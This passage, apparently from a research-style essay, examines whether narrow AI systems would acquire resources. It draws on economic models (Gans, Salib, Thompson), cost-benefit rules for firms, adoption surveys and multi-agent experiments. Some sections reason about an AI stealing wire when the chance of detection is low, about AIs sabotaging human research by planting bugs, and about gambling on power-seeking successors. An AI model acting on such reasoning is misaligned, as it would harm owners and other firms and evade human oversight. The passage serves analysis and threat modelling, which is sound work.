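We can partly repair this by separating placing orders at the list price, which might take almost no resources, from bargaining, which the AI would have to spend resources to learn. On this reading, a powerless AI could buy wire but would not learn to bargain hard for it. Gans doesn't make this distinction, though, so we can't tell from the model whether a factory AI would learn to negotiate.

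The claim that humans cannot lose is also too strong. A voluntary sale of wire should benefit both the buyer and the seller, but if the AI buys a great deal of wire, other manufacturers will pay more for theirs. Even if Gans is right, his argument gives a reason to expect only that the AI won't seize resources. It could still spend most of its time acquiring them without seizing them.

### Why the AI would not build a stronger one

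So far the AI has bought power as if it came in sacks. Gans then asks how an AI would actually improve itself, and makes two assumptions:

- **A1:** an AI can improve itself only by employing one or more other AIs with targeted goals.
- **A2:** improving power requires capabilities for accumulating power.

Together they mean that a paperclip AI that wants more power must switch on a specialist whose goal is power. Gans bases A1 on the economic argument for the division of labour, which he traces to Charles Babbage. For example, a paperclip AI might build one specialist for research, to turn wood products into suitable metal, and another for power accumulation, to pull down buildings for their metal.

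Building a specialist creates what Gans calls a *control problem* if the new AI has different interests from its maker, ends up stronger, and wants more resources than its maker and everyone weaker hold combined. People who worry about the paperclip AI think humans will face this problem when they switch it on. Gans suggests that the paperclip AI would face the same problem when it switched on a specialist in power.

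Under A1 and A2, no AI with some other goal will activate an AI whose goal is to accumulate power (Proposition 3). Such a specialist would spend everything it gets on becoming more powerful and return nothing. It could also take whatever its maker holds, because its maker has zero strength. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips if it activated the specialist and some if it didn't, so it leaves the specialist switched off. It does switch on research AIs, because it can withhold resources from them, and they decline to build a power specialist for the same reason it did. The paperclip AI therefore keeps getting better at making paperclips without getting better at taking resources.

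Gans argues that even if the paperclip AI gave the specialist a better goal, such as collecting resources and handing them over, the specialist would have to switch itself off once it had finished. If it thinks its maker might need it again, or might need more power, it has a reason to stay on and keep accumulating, which would use resources that could have become paperclips.

This is a good argument against assuming that AIs can easily control each other, but it depends heavily on A1. Gans argues that specialists improve faster, and then assumes that using them is the *only* way to improve. If an AI can also get better at taking resources by itself, even slowly, it can avoid the specialist and Proposition 2 applies again, perhaps with a higher $k$.

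### A small chance of a very large gain

In *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, an earlier Digitopoly post about the paper, Gans writes that the paperclip AI would have to be "100 percent certain" of keeping control before it improved itself in this way. This is wrong for an AI that simply maximises the expected number of paperclips.

Let $m$ be the number of clips it will make if it stays as it is, $M$ the number that a powerful successor would make if it kept the goal, and $p$ the probability that it does keep it. If the goal is lost, assume there are no clips at all. The AI builds the successor when

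$$pM + (1-p)\cdot 0 > m, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{m}{M}.$$

Suppose the factory would make a billion clips in its lifetime, and the Earth contains enough matter for about $10^{27}$ clips of one gram each. Then the AI should build the successor if the chance that the successor keeps the goal is better than one in $10^{18}$. If the chance is one in a million, building it yields $10^{21}$ expected clips, compared with $10^9$ from not building it. The AI also can't leave the risk to others, because nobody else is likely to build a powerful paperclip maximiser.

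Proposition 3 follows logically in the model, where $p$ is exactly zero because the specialist wants power and never makes a clip. But it is hard to see why a superintelligence should be that confident of failure, and any ordinary amount of doubt would reverse its decision.

The calculation depends heavily on the AI valuing the last clip as much as the first. Naudé (2022) notes in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that this kind of reasoning also implies you should hand your wallet to an unarmed mugger who promises to return with a fortune. He cites the view that expected utility theory must either limit utility or allow tiny probabilities to be ignored. If a billion clips already give the AI 90 percent of its maximum possible utility, it should take the gamble only when $p$ exceeds 0.9.

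The gain from building a power-seeking successor can also be small. The plant in our example has six tonnes of wire and needs ten. If the successor would at best bring in the missing four tonnes and at worst lose the six, the controller should build it only if $p$ is above 6/10. An AI whose goal needs only a factory's worth of resources has much less reason to gamble than one that could use the whole planet, so Gans's conclusion is more plausible for a limited controller than for the superintelligence he wrote about.

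### Improving without a separate machine

Gans makes one exception, for what he calls an *integrated* AI, which could learn and change while remaining committed to its original goal. It would never have to hand power to a separate agent, so the outcome of Proposition 2 would return. He says that his paper can't settle whether such an AI is possible, and that researchers should concentrate on this question. He repeats the warning in his column, where he says the reassuring result fails if AIs can "just do it".

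This exception is large. We don't usually say that a person who learns to negotiate has created a second person whom she must control. Some changes to an AI are more drastic, and retraining could alter its goals. But a general-purpose model can get better at bargaining without retraining, by reading a supplier's old invoices before it makes an offer. It is hard to see a control problem here, and the extra skill might be all the model needs to get the wire.

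### Salib's successor problem

The law professor Peter Salib agrees with Gans that an AI would have reason to avoid improving itself, but thinks Gans relied on the wrong assumptions. Gans assumed that an AI could improve only by creating narrower AIs that specialize in gaining power, and that it could never solve the *alignment problem*, the problem of getting a more capable system to pursue the goals its maker wants. Salib calls both assumptions debatable and tries to show that the conclusion holds without them.

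Salib begins with a paperclip AI that builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The steel collector takes apart the hardware on which the paperclip AI runs. The paperclip AI could try to prevent this by copying its own goal into the new system, since it may have access to the code that defines its reward. But if that code rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the copy becomes a stronger competitor for the same steel. Salib expects such self-centred goals to be common, because a system rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would learn very little from that reward.

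Salib argues that two systems sharing a single reward, so that every clip counts for both, could still value different things, because an AI may not learn to pursue its reward. Suppose training rewarded the first AI for clips and it learned to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same reward, finds that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting instead. The successor makes more clips, but by the first AI's values the project has failed. The first AI can't just copy its values into the successor, because they are spread over billions of numbers rather than written in the code, and nobody, including the AI, knows how to read those numbers.

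Salib's evidence that systems learn such substitute goals comes from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent in a virtual world to open chests with keys, and rewarded it only for opening chests. There were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. They then put the agent in a world with twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys, though half were useless. Salib uses this to show that an AI can't count on its successor to share its goals. The result is more worrying in the factory case, because an agent with a narrow task learned to gather a resource that was scarce in training and kept gathering it after it had enough.

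Salib also considers milder forms of improvement. An AI might run many exact copies of itself, but copies with self-centred goals would compete, and large groups can behave in ways that none of their members want. He considers faster hardware relatively low-risk for the AI, though he thinks a great increase in speed could still change its priorities.

Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger in doing so, and to align the improved version. He thinks recognising the danger is easiest and alignment is hardest, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can do advanced AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that gained the abilities in this order would know enough to stop before it could safely continue. He therefore predicted in 2024 that progress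 would level off temporarily at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People may well keep building stronger systems regardless, so continued progress would not by itself show that he was wrong about the AIs' incentives.

The gamble on a small chance is a problem for Salib too, but a smaller one, because his AI can wait, work on alignment, and improve itself later with much better odds. If the eventual prize is the same, waiting is better whenever the AI is more likely to survive long enough to solve alignment than a hasty successor is to happen to keep the goal. An AI that expects its owner to replace it next month might still prefer to improve itself right away, and Salib notes that people tend to stop running obsolete models.

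None of this gives an AI much reason not to take other people's steel. Salib's argument covers only systems with some model of their own goals, which excludes the pure scheduler, and it concerns only self-improvement. He says that AIs could hack and deceive without improving themselves. His example of a troublesome instrumental goal is a cleaning robot that finds no vacuum cleaner in a house and steals one. He also suggests that AIs might sabotage human research to prevent stronger successors, by planting bugs in code or damaging hardware. An AI might therefore seek control over other people's resources because it wanted to avoid self-improvement.

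### Small worlds

Naudé reaches a reassuring conclusion about narrow AI with a different argument, based on a distinction that the statistician Leonard Savage explained with two proverbs. In a *small world*, you can consider every possible outcome in advance, so you can always look before you leap. In a *large world*, you have to cross some bridges when you come to them. Savage thought that maximising expected utility was suitable for small worlds and much less useful in large ones.

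Naudé argues that builders of AI confine their systems to small worlds through the data and algorithms they provide, and that narrow systems may not behave rationally outside their own domain. They can still be unsafe, but he sees no urgent danger that they will pursue goals of their own against ours. He also describes Kuriksha (2021), which modelled agents that learned how much to save by reinforcement learning. Agents that learned while poor saved badly once they became rich, and vice versa. If even saving doesn't transfer from one level of wealth to another, we shouldn't expect an AI that learned to schedule to start buying things.

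The argument applies much better to the pure scheduler than to a general-purpose model with an email account, which can encounter suppliers and offers that nobody listed beforehand. In November 2022, Naudé described the AI of the time as narrow and nowhere near general intelligence. A small world can also include a way to get more resources, such as the "low stock" box that the scheduler learned to tick.

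Naudé accepts that a smart system with a goal will develop instrumental goals. He also expects AI agents to face fewer computational limits than people, and says they may learn with less effort. In Gans's model this would mean a lower $k$, and if $k$ fell below 1 the AI would take everything.

### Trading, taxing and stealing

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers an AI that, unlike Gans's, does not have to pay for its power. This AI gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc, which humans own. Thompson points out that even an AI strong enough to control all its sub-agents, a harder case than Gans's, would look for the cheapest way to get the zinc.

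Suppose the AI is too strong for anyone to punish and humans have nowhere to go. It can *steal*, taking everything now, after which humans produce much less. Or it can *tax*, taking a moderate amount in every period and leaving people enough to make production worthwhile. Call the payoff from stealing $S$ in the first period and $s$ in every later one, and the payoff from taxing $T$ in each period. Let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the value the AI places today on one unit in the next period. The AI taxes if

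$$\delta(S-s) \geq S-T.$$

With $S=10$, $T=6$ and $s=2$, the AI taxes rather than steals if $\delta$ is at least 0.5. The same inequality applies if there are several powerful AIs and humans can move their zinc business between them. In that case, production falls after a theft because people leave.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future, but that doesn't follow for a trained system. A controller whose reward covers only the next hour is extremely impatient, however long its hardware might last. The model also requires humans to be more useful to the AI as zinc producers than the land, energy and metal they use would be if it used them itself. An outcome that counts as a success in the model can still be quite bad. Thompson says the same logic covers enslavement, with the AI keeping its slaves healthy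 because that raises output.

The AI doesn't trade in either of these cases, but it does in a third, where it has only one opportunity to deal with humans and they respond by producing barely enough for themselves. There is then nothing worth stealing, so a sufficiently patient AI pays in advance for zinc that doesn't yet exist. If trading is worth 5 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 4, the AI pays when a unit received at the later stage is worth at least 0.8 of a unit now. This result depends on assuming that trading with discouraged humans is better for the AI than stealing from them, whereas in the taxing case Thompson assumes the reverse. Both assumptions could be true in different circumstances, but the choice between them largely determines whether the AI trades.

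The benchmark case, in which humans can still punish the AI, is much closer to a factory. Thompson's AI would prefer to steal if nobody responded, but it does better by trading than by stealing and being punished. It therefore trades if the threat of punishment is credible, meaning that humans lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. This predicts that an AI would buy large amounts of a resource but might steal small ones. If the other plant loses four tonnes of wire, its manager will investigate, but she may not if it loses four kilograms.

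Thompson assumes that humans always notice. Suppose instead that they notice with probability $q$, and that the controller gets 10 from an undetected theft, 6 from buying, and $-10$ when it is caught. Stealing is then better if

$$10(1-q) - 10q > 6,$$

so the controller diverts the wire whenever the chance of detection is below 20 percent. The calculation also assumes that being caught matters to the controller. With a reward that counts only boxes, it doesn't, unless the owner subtracts the fine from the reward or takes back the wire before the controller can use it.

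## What firms pay for when they deploy AI

In the models of Gans and Thompson, the AI works out whether acquiring resources is worth what it would give up. A factory owner does a similar calculation earlier, when choosing the system's capabilities and what it may do with the factory's money.

Let $G$ be the yearly gain a firm expects from adding a capability. Let $B$ be the cost of building it, spread over the years of use, $R$ the yearly cost of running it, and $S$ the yearly cost of supervising it, including the damage from mistakes the supervisors miss. The firm adds the capability only if

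$$G > B + R + S.$$

The same rule applies to the authority to use a capability. Someone can set up a login to the purchasing system in an hour, so $B$ is close to zero. But a person then has to check the orders, so $S$ may be large.

Defenders of this rule conclude that a firm would not teach a factory scheduler to trade. The plant would need records of past negotiations, engineers to train the system on them, and a buyer to read its letters before they went out. In return, it would save part of an existing employee's working week. Gans had to make assumptions about the AI's goals to show that it would not spend resources to gain power. This argument requires no such assumptions, because the firm never buys the skill, but it does require $B$ to be large.

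### Which vision tasks were worth automating

Computer vision, software that interprets images, has better cost data than most of AI. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) picked out 420 tasks that such software might do, like inspecting products for damage, from a US government database of about 19,000 work tasks. They asked people who knew each job how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated what a firm would pay to adapt an existing vision model to that accuracy, and compared this with what it pays people to do the task. In their model, a firm automates only if the system is cheaper than the workers over five years.

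Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year. They assume the engineering work alone would cost $1,765,000 at the start and about $243,000 a year afterwards, so it is cheaper for the bakers to keep checking the ingredients themselves.

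As with the bakery, most vision work across the economy would not be worth automating; the tasks worth automating account for only 23 percent of the pay for vision work. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9 percent of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If data and computing were free and the engineering took only a small team, the 23 percent would rise to 49. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, 80 percent of vision tasks were technically feasible to automate, and the cost of customising systems to each business explains much of the gap between what is feasible and what is worthwhile.

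These prices are from 2022 and 2023, and the estimates for about 40 percent of the tasks are extrapolations because those tasks need more accuracy than the cost data covered. The 2024 model also requires the software to replace the worker at a task completely. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, dropped that requirement and let firms automate part of a task. The last few points of accuracy are by far the most expensive, so a firm may do best by having the software handle only the easy cases. They estimate that firms acting alone would automate work that accounts for 10.8 percent of the pay for vision tasks software could do, and that tasks automated completely would account for only 2.4 percent.

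Both studies support the claim that firms don't buy some useful capabilities, but they also calculate what happens when many firms share one system. If a single system did each task for the whole US economy, the share worth automating would rise from 23 to 88 percent in the 2024 study, and from 10.8 to 99.6 percent in the 2026 study. The share rises because each firm pays only a tiny part of $B$, while the work and the wages stay the same.

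Svanberg and colleagues doubted that firms would share systems this widely soon, because vendors would have to win over thousands of customers and many firms would not hand over the data the system needs. These are good reasons to doubt that one inspection system will soon serve every factory, but they are less convincing for a product that people already use for other things.

### Who uses AI, and for what

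The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20 to 23 percent expected to use it within six months. The share reached 24.6 percent in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, slightly above what firms had expected, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. These figures can't be compared directly with those from before November 2025, because the Census Bureau then stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

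Large firms use AI more, as we would expect if building it is expensive. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive surveys up to early October and found that 40.7 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI. But size makes little difference among the smallest firms. The share was 23.3 percent for firms with one to four employees and 21.1 percent for those with five to nine. If every user had to pay for something like the bakery's camera system, hardly any of these firms would use AI. They are presumably using something with a very low $B$.

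A survey suggests that few small businesses using AI have narrow systems built for them. In August 2026, the bank Goldman Sachs questioned 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small firms. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 86 percent of those who used AI relied on general chatbots, while 18 percent used agents and 12 percent had custom-built systems. Nearly three-quarters paid nothing or less than $100 a month. Owners who have taken a business course aren't typical, though, and few of them are likely to use AI for tasks such as scheduling a production line.

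Most firms that use AI use it for only a few things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper based on data from November 2025 to January 2026, found that 57 percent of these firms used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, a much higher rate than in the Census paper. Yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

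This fits the decision rule, under which firms try AI where it is cheap and stop where it doesn't pay. But the surveys count uses of AI, so a firm that has a chatbot write its advertisements counts the same as one that lets an agent place orders. A firm that uses AI only for advertisements may also have a model that can negotiate.

### A controller that may change only a few settings

AI that controls data-centre cooling is a good real-world example of a narrow optimiser, built to keep computers cool with as little energy as possible. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. It predicts how different combinations of cooling settings would affect energy use, then chooses the one that should use the least energy while meeting a set of safety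 constraints. The data centre's own control system checks each instruction against the operators' limits before carrying it out. The AI discards actions it has little confidence in, and the operators can take back control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of around 30 percent.

An AI system that manages cooling has detailed information about that task, but it has no way to buy electricity or negotiate with a power company. It also has an incentive to use less of a resource, so if it became much better at its job, the operators' bill would fall.

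The system's history fits less well with the idea that firms keep AI under tight control. An earlier version only recommended settings, and people decided whether to apply them. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the firm let the next version apply the settings itself.

### Are bounded services enough?

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can get what they want from even very advanced AI without building systems that act on broad goals of their own. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes advanced AI as an expanding set of services, each of which performs a task somebody wants done. One of those services is developing new ones, so the collection could come to cover almost any task without any single service needing to. He argues that practical tasks are naturally bounded in scope and duration, or can be made so. For example,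 a translation system takes in one text, produces another, and is finished.

An AI built for one narrow task can have far more knowledge than the task seems to require. A good translator of business letters needs knowledge of how people haggle, but it has no incentive to haggle for itself. So Drexler would not be troubled by a scheduler that had read a thousand purchase contracts. Of the four conditions, the scheduler would meet knowledge and perhaps skill, but not incentive or access.

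Drexler also argues against instrumental convergence using Bostrom's idea that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, a very intelligent system can have a goal that extra resources wouldn't help it achieve, such as finding the best schedule for today with the wire in stock. This shows that such systems are possible, but whether firms would choose them depends on competition. Drexler claims that general agents offer no compelling value over services, and that competitive pressure gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

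The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that acts gets more done than one that gives advice and waits for a person to follow it. It should also learn better, because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. Firms that require a person to carry out the AI's advice would then lose business to firms that don't.

The cooling system supports part of each argument. Google removed the person from the loop, for roughly the reason Gwern gives, but the AI still controlled only cooling equipment. Competition pushes a firm to let its AI act faster wherever waiting for people is expensive, but not to give the AI new kinds of action unless those would also bring in money. Drexler's point about strategic decisions offers little reassurance here, because an order for four tonnes of wire is a small, frequent choice that managers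 at a busy plant would like to stop making by hand, not a strategic decision.

Drexler recognises that AI systems may pursue resources in some circumstances, such as when somebody wants a service that acquires them. Firms already pay people in purchasing departments to provide that service.

### Where bargaining pays

Walmart has too many suppliers for its buyers to negotiate with each one, so it used to give many of the smaller ones standard terms. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek et al., 2022) describes a pilot in which a chatbot made by Pactum negotiated with 89 of these suppliers. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent of them, against a target of 20 percent, and saved Walmart an average of 1.5 percent on the spending it negotiated.

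The decision rule explains this quite well. A skilled buyer's afternoon may be worth more than 1.5 percent of a small contract, so nobody had been bargaining over these contracts. Software made the bargaining cheap enough to be worthwhile, and Walmart has enough small contracts to spread the cost of a specialised system. A single paperclip plant doesn't, so defenders of the rule expect its scheduling system to keep doing only scheduling.

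The economics are different for a general-purpose model, because its developer spreads the cost of training over customers with many different jobs. In the cases Svanberg and colleagues studied, the firms sharing a system all used it for the same task and received only the skill they had asked for. A factory that uses a general-purpose model for scheduling also gets whatever the model can do with contracts, code and persuasive letters, because the developer has no reason to remove those skills for one customer.

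Suppose a plant spends $2 million a year on wire, and bargaining saves it 1.5 percent, as in Walmart's pilot, or $30,000 a year. The cheapest system that Svanberg and colleagues considered had free data and computing, but needed $165,000 of engineering at the start and $122,840 in each of five years. At their discount rate of 5 percent, that is about $159,000 a year. They were pricing vision systems, so this is only a rough guide to what a negotiator would cost.

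| Yearly amount | Negotiator built for the plant | General-purpose model that already does the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on wire | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Building and maintenance | $159,000 | $0 |
| Extra usage fees | $0 | $1,200 |
| A buyer's time for checking, 200 hours at $50 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss from bad contracts, 5 percent chance of losing $100,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
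| Net gain | −$144,000 | $13,800 |

The plant would never build the negotiator, but one that bought more than about $11.6 million of wire a year would, so even the original argument applies only to fairly small buyers. With the general-purpose model, bargaining is worth trying for a plant that buys $2 million of wire a year. The saving in the table is probably too high, because Walmart's chatbot dealt with suppliers nobody had been negotiating with, while this plant already employs buyers. But if the plant already pays for the model, the saving has to cover only fees, checking and mistakes.

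Firms still have good reasons to buy specialised systems. A small optimisation program can assign coils to machines without any training on text, and may well do it faster and more reliably than a language model. Svanberg and colleagues thought general-purpose models would not displace specialised ones entirely, because much of the necessary data never leaves the firm. They describe a manufacturer that wanted software to recognise its own spare parts from customers' photographs, which no outside developer could have trained a model to do without the firm's data. They also expected progress in general models to slow as training became more expensive. That forecast, from early 2024, looks weaker now that language models have improved.

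Li and colleagues also estimate the cost of adapting fairly small models to a single task. They note in passing that a very large model would fully automate tasks of reasonable complexity in their setting, but they leave such models out because most industrial tasks are simple, like deciding whether a part has a defect. That choice is sensible for measuring the cost of defect inspection, but we can't use their estimates to learn what a plant gets when it rents a large model instead.

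Bargaining is also much easier to bundle than recognising spare parts. Svanberg and colleagues accept that language generalises across contexts better than vision, and that firms often already have plenty of text. Most of the missing knowledge about this plant and supplier is in old emails and invoices, which a general-purpose model could read before writing its first offer.

The decision rule therefore leads to different results for the two kinds of narrow optimiser. A plant that buys a program trained only on schedules gets no bargaining skill, for the reasons its defenders give, but one that uses a general-purpose model for the same job probably gets some, whether or not anyone wants it. A plant may also use both, with the model running the optimisation program and explaining its schedules to the staff.

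### From skill to access

When the skill comes free, the firm still has to decide what to let the model do with it. For each permission, such as an email account or a purchasing login, the firm can ask whether the expected gain exceeds the cost of supervision. It can lower that cost by limiting the permission. If the model may order only from an approved list and spend at most $5,000 a week, the firm doesn't need to worry about a $100,000 order for the wrong wire.

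The rule is useful for this reason, but it protects against less than its defenders suggest. They said the scheduler would not acquire steel because it wouldn't know how. If the model does know how, the safeguard is instead a setting in the purchasing software or the model's own tendency to stay within the job.

Permissions can also come in bundles. A scheduling model needs to read the inventory table, but the plant's software may not offer a read-only login. An owner who gives the model the standard login also lets it reserve another plant's wire. Creating a narrower login takes someone's time, and the firm may decide it isn't worth the trouble.

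The calculation also leaves out losses that fall on other people. $S$ doesn't include higher wire prices for other manufacturers. If the model persuades a supplier to redirect a neighbouring firm's delivery, that firm's loss is also left out unless it sues or the supplier complains. A firm could therefore follow the rule perfectly and still give its AI more authority than would be good for everyone.

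Firms often end up using AI without any calculation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers sometimes use AI in firms that haven't formally adopted it. In the Goldman Sachs survey, about 74 percent of owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Suppose a buyer pastes a steel supplier's offer into a chatbot and sends back whatever it suggests. The chatbot has no login or budget, and the firm never decided to automate purchasing, but the chatbot has still taken part in a negotiation through someone who has access.

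The chatbot in this example acquires nothing without being asked. The adoption figures don't show any AI seeking resources on its own, but they give a rough idea of how many systems might have the means to do so. Experiments such as simulated shopkeeping are a better guide to what a model does once somebody gives it a budget.

### Is the AI still something the firm buys?

The decision rule treats an AI like a milling machine, which a firm buys, uses and switches off. Some AI researchers think this view seriously misleads economists about artificial general intelligence, by which they mean a system that could found and run a company, do research and learn new skills by itself. Economists divide the inputs to production into labour and capital. They count an AI as capital because it isn't human, and so they tend to assume that it won't look for work, start a business or want anything.

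The critics also object to the assumption that a market for such systems would stabilize. A larger population doesn't run out of work, because people find new things to do, and manufactured goods usually become cheaper as firms make more of them. Both effects would apply to an AI that could do any job and be mass-produced, so making more of it would create more uses for it and lower its price, with no obvious stopping point. $B$ and $R$ would then keep falling, and today's list of capabilities not worth buying would soon be out of date.

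Gans and Thompson's most direct challenge is that a sufficiently powerful party may do better by taking than by trading. Their models include this possibility. The decision rule, in which a firm asks whether trading skill is worth paying for, leaves it out because it assumes that the AI will use the skill on the firm's behalf.

Some replies defend the economists. One is that they understand general intelligence but don't expect it soon, so when they discuss AI they mean the narrow kind. Another is that a market can balance at today's price while supply and demand keep changing, and that shortages of chips and electricity would slow any explosion. Economists are also doing more work on AI that could transform the economy. But other economists agree with the criticism and say they recognise the blind spot in their colleagues.

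Consumers want films and cars for their own sake, but an AI presumably doesn't. Some therefore argue that an AI's spending would just reflect its owners' wishes, and ordinary economics would still apply. Critics reply that some people spend their fortunes on ambitious projects like rockets, and acquire money and skills because the project needs them. An AI with a large enough project could do the same, even if its owner chose the project.

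The critics' argument is instrumental convergence in economic terms, and its strength depends on the size of the project. A scheduler that has to get the paperclip plant ten tonnes of wire this week has far less need to acquire resources than the founder of a rocket company, so the owner's calculation describes the scheduler's situation fairly well. The critics' argument becomes much stronger if the owner gives a capable agent the company's bank account and tells it to "grow the business", because the owner has then asked it to acquire resources and left it to decide which capabilities are worth paying for.

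## Experiments with systems trained from scratch on one task

A program trained only on schedules could learn skills that the plant buying it didn't pay for, as the scheduler did when it learned to tick the "low stock" box. Researchers have trained systems with no prior knowledge by rewarding them for one outcome, and some of these systems learned to seize objects, trade fruit or keep prices high. What they learned depended heavily on the actions their designers let them take.

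### Seizing boxes in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in an area with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. An agent that strayed too far outside the play area received a penalty of 10. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40 percent, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

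An agent could move, grab an object in front of it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The reward included no term for boxes or ramps.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before building. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then ride the box to the shelter, which worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along while holding the box beneath it. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

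The hiders took control of the ramps, which they had no use for themselves, so that the seekers couldn't use them. This is resource acquisition by taking, and it emerged from a reward for staying out of sight. Turner and colleagues, quoted in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), had conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Here trained agents did something similar on a small scale.

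Taking boxes was also very easy in this world, because nobody owned them and seizing one took only a little time. In Gans's terms, the cost of power over nearby objects was close to zero. When time ran short, the hiders took less, and teams of one or two often failed to lock everything before the seekers could move.

With the standard settings, the agents needed 132 million games, or 34 hours of training on a large computing system, to reach the stage of locking ramps. Runs with much smaller batches of experience never converged. In a less varied environment, with one agent on each side, no walls, and the objects always in the same places, only two stages emerged.

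Baker and colleagues credit the progress to competition, because each team's new trick gave the other team a new problem to solve. An agent trained alone on a fixed task has little left to learn after solving it. This applies to a scheduler that practises on simulated shifts, so we should expect less progress from it than from the hiders. A scheduler that competed with other plants' schedulers for the same wire would be more like the hiders.

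Two variants of the game included food, and they show that we can't predict how an agent will try to control a resource just from knowing it has an incentive to. In one, 50 food pellets were scattered around, the seekers earned reward for eating them, and the hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. In the other variant, hiders could earn extra reward by eating food that kept reappearing in new places. They built a fort around the feeding area when it was small, but when it was larger they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

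Baker and colleagues also tested whether skill at hide-and-seek carried over to five other tasks with the same kinds of objects and moves. Agents that had played hide-and-seek did slightly better than the alternatives on three. They learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents starting from nothing, even though they had already built shelters in hide-and-seek. If that skill barely transfers to a similar task, it seems unlikely that learning to seize boxes would make an agent seek resources in general.

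### Learning to barter

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind studied whether agents would learn to get things by trade. Their simulated world, Fruit Market, holds ten agents at a time. Apple Farmers always succeed in picking apples but have only a 5 percent chance per step of picking bananas, and they get a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. The numbers are reversed for Banana Farmers. Agents lose 0.25 for each tile they walk, and an agent that hasn't eaten for 30 steps loses 1 at every further step until it eats.

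Each agent has 28 moves. Seven control movement, two are for eating, and the other nineteen set or cancel an offer such as "give 1 apple for 2 bananas". When two agents within four tiles of each other make compatible offers, the environment swaps the fruit automatically, so neither can take the other's fruit without giving its own.

The agents began trading early and kept trading over an average of 800 million steps each. Apple Farmers grew apples and swapped them for bananas to eat, so apples had become mostly a means of getting bananas. Nobody had programmed a price, but prices responded to supply. When apple trees were twice as common as banana trees, the agents settled on three apples for two bananas.

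Some agents became merchants. In one map, walls separated a region rich in apples from one rich in bananas, and agents in a neutral region between them could trade with both sides. When the neutral region had only a quarter of its usual trees, half of the agents there learned to buy fruit where it was cheap and sell it where it was expensive. Apple Farmers who did this earned 22 percent more than Apple Farmers who didn't, and for Banana Farmers the difference was 32 percent. No merchants appeared when the neutral region had half its usual trees or more.

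This result partly supports both sides of the debate about narrow systems. Some agents learned to act as merchants even though nobody designed them to. But they did so only when growing fruit had come to bring little reward, and even then half the agents missed a profitable opportunity that nearby agents had found.

Trade itself was surprisingly fragile. Johanson and colleagues changed the rules in several ways and trained new agents each time:

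| Change to Fruit Market | What happened to trade |
|---|---|
| No penalty for hunger | Almost none |
| No penalty for hunger, and each farmer can pick only one kind of fruit | Emerged, but later |
| Walking costs 1 per tile instead of 0.25 | Largely disappeared |
| Two offers must match exactly | Little or none in 4 of 14 populations |
| An older learning algorithm | None |
| Moves for dropping or giving fruit instead of making offers | None |

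The hunger penalty affected what agents learned, even though trained agents almost never incur it. Without it, they ate their fruit at once and spent much of their time picking their preferred kind, so they had nothing to offer and never learned what offers were for. The penalty gave them a reason to carry some spare fruit, and while carrying it they sometimes made an offer by chance. The spare coils beside the factory controller's machines could have the same effect if the controller also had a button for swapping them.

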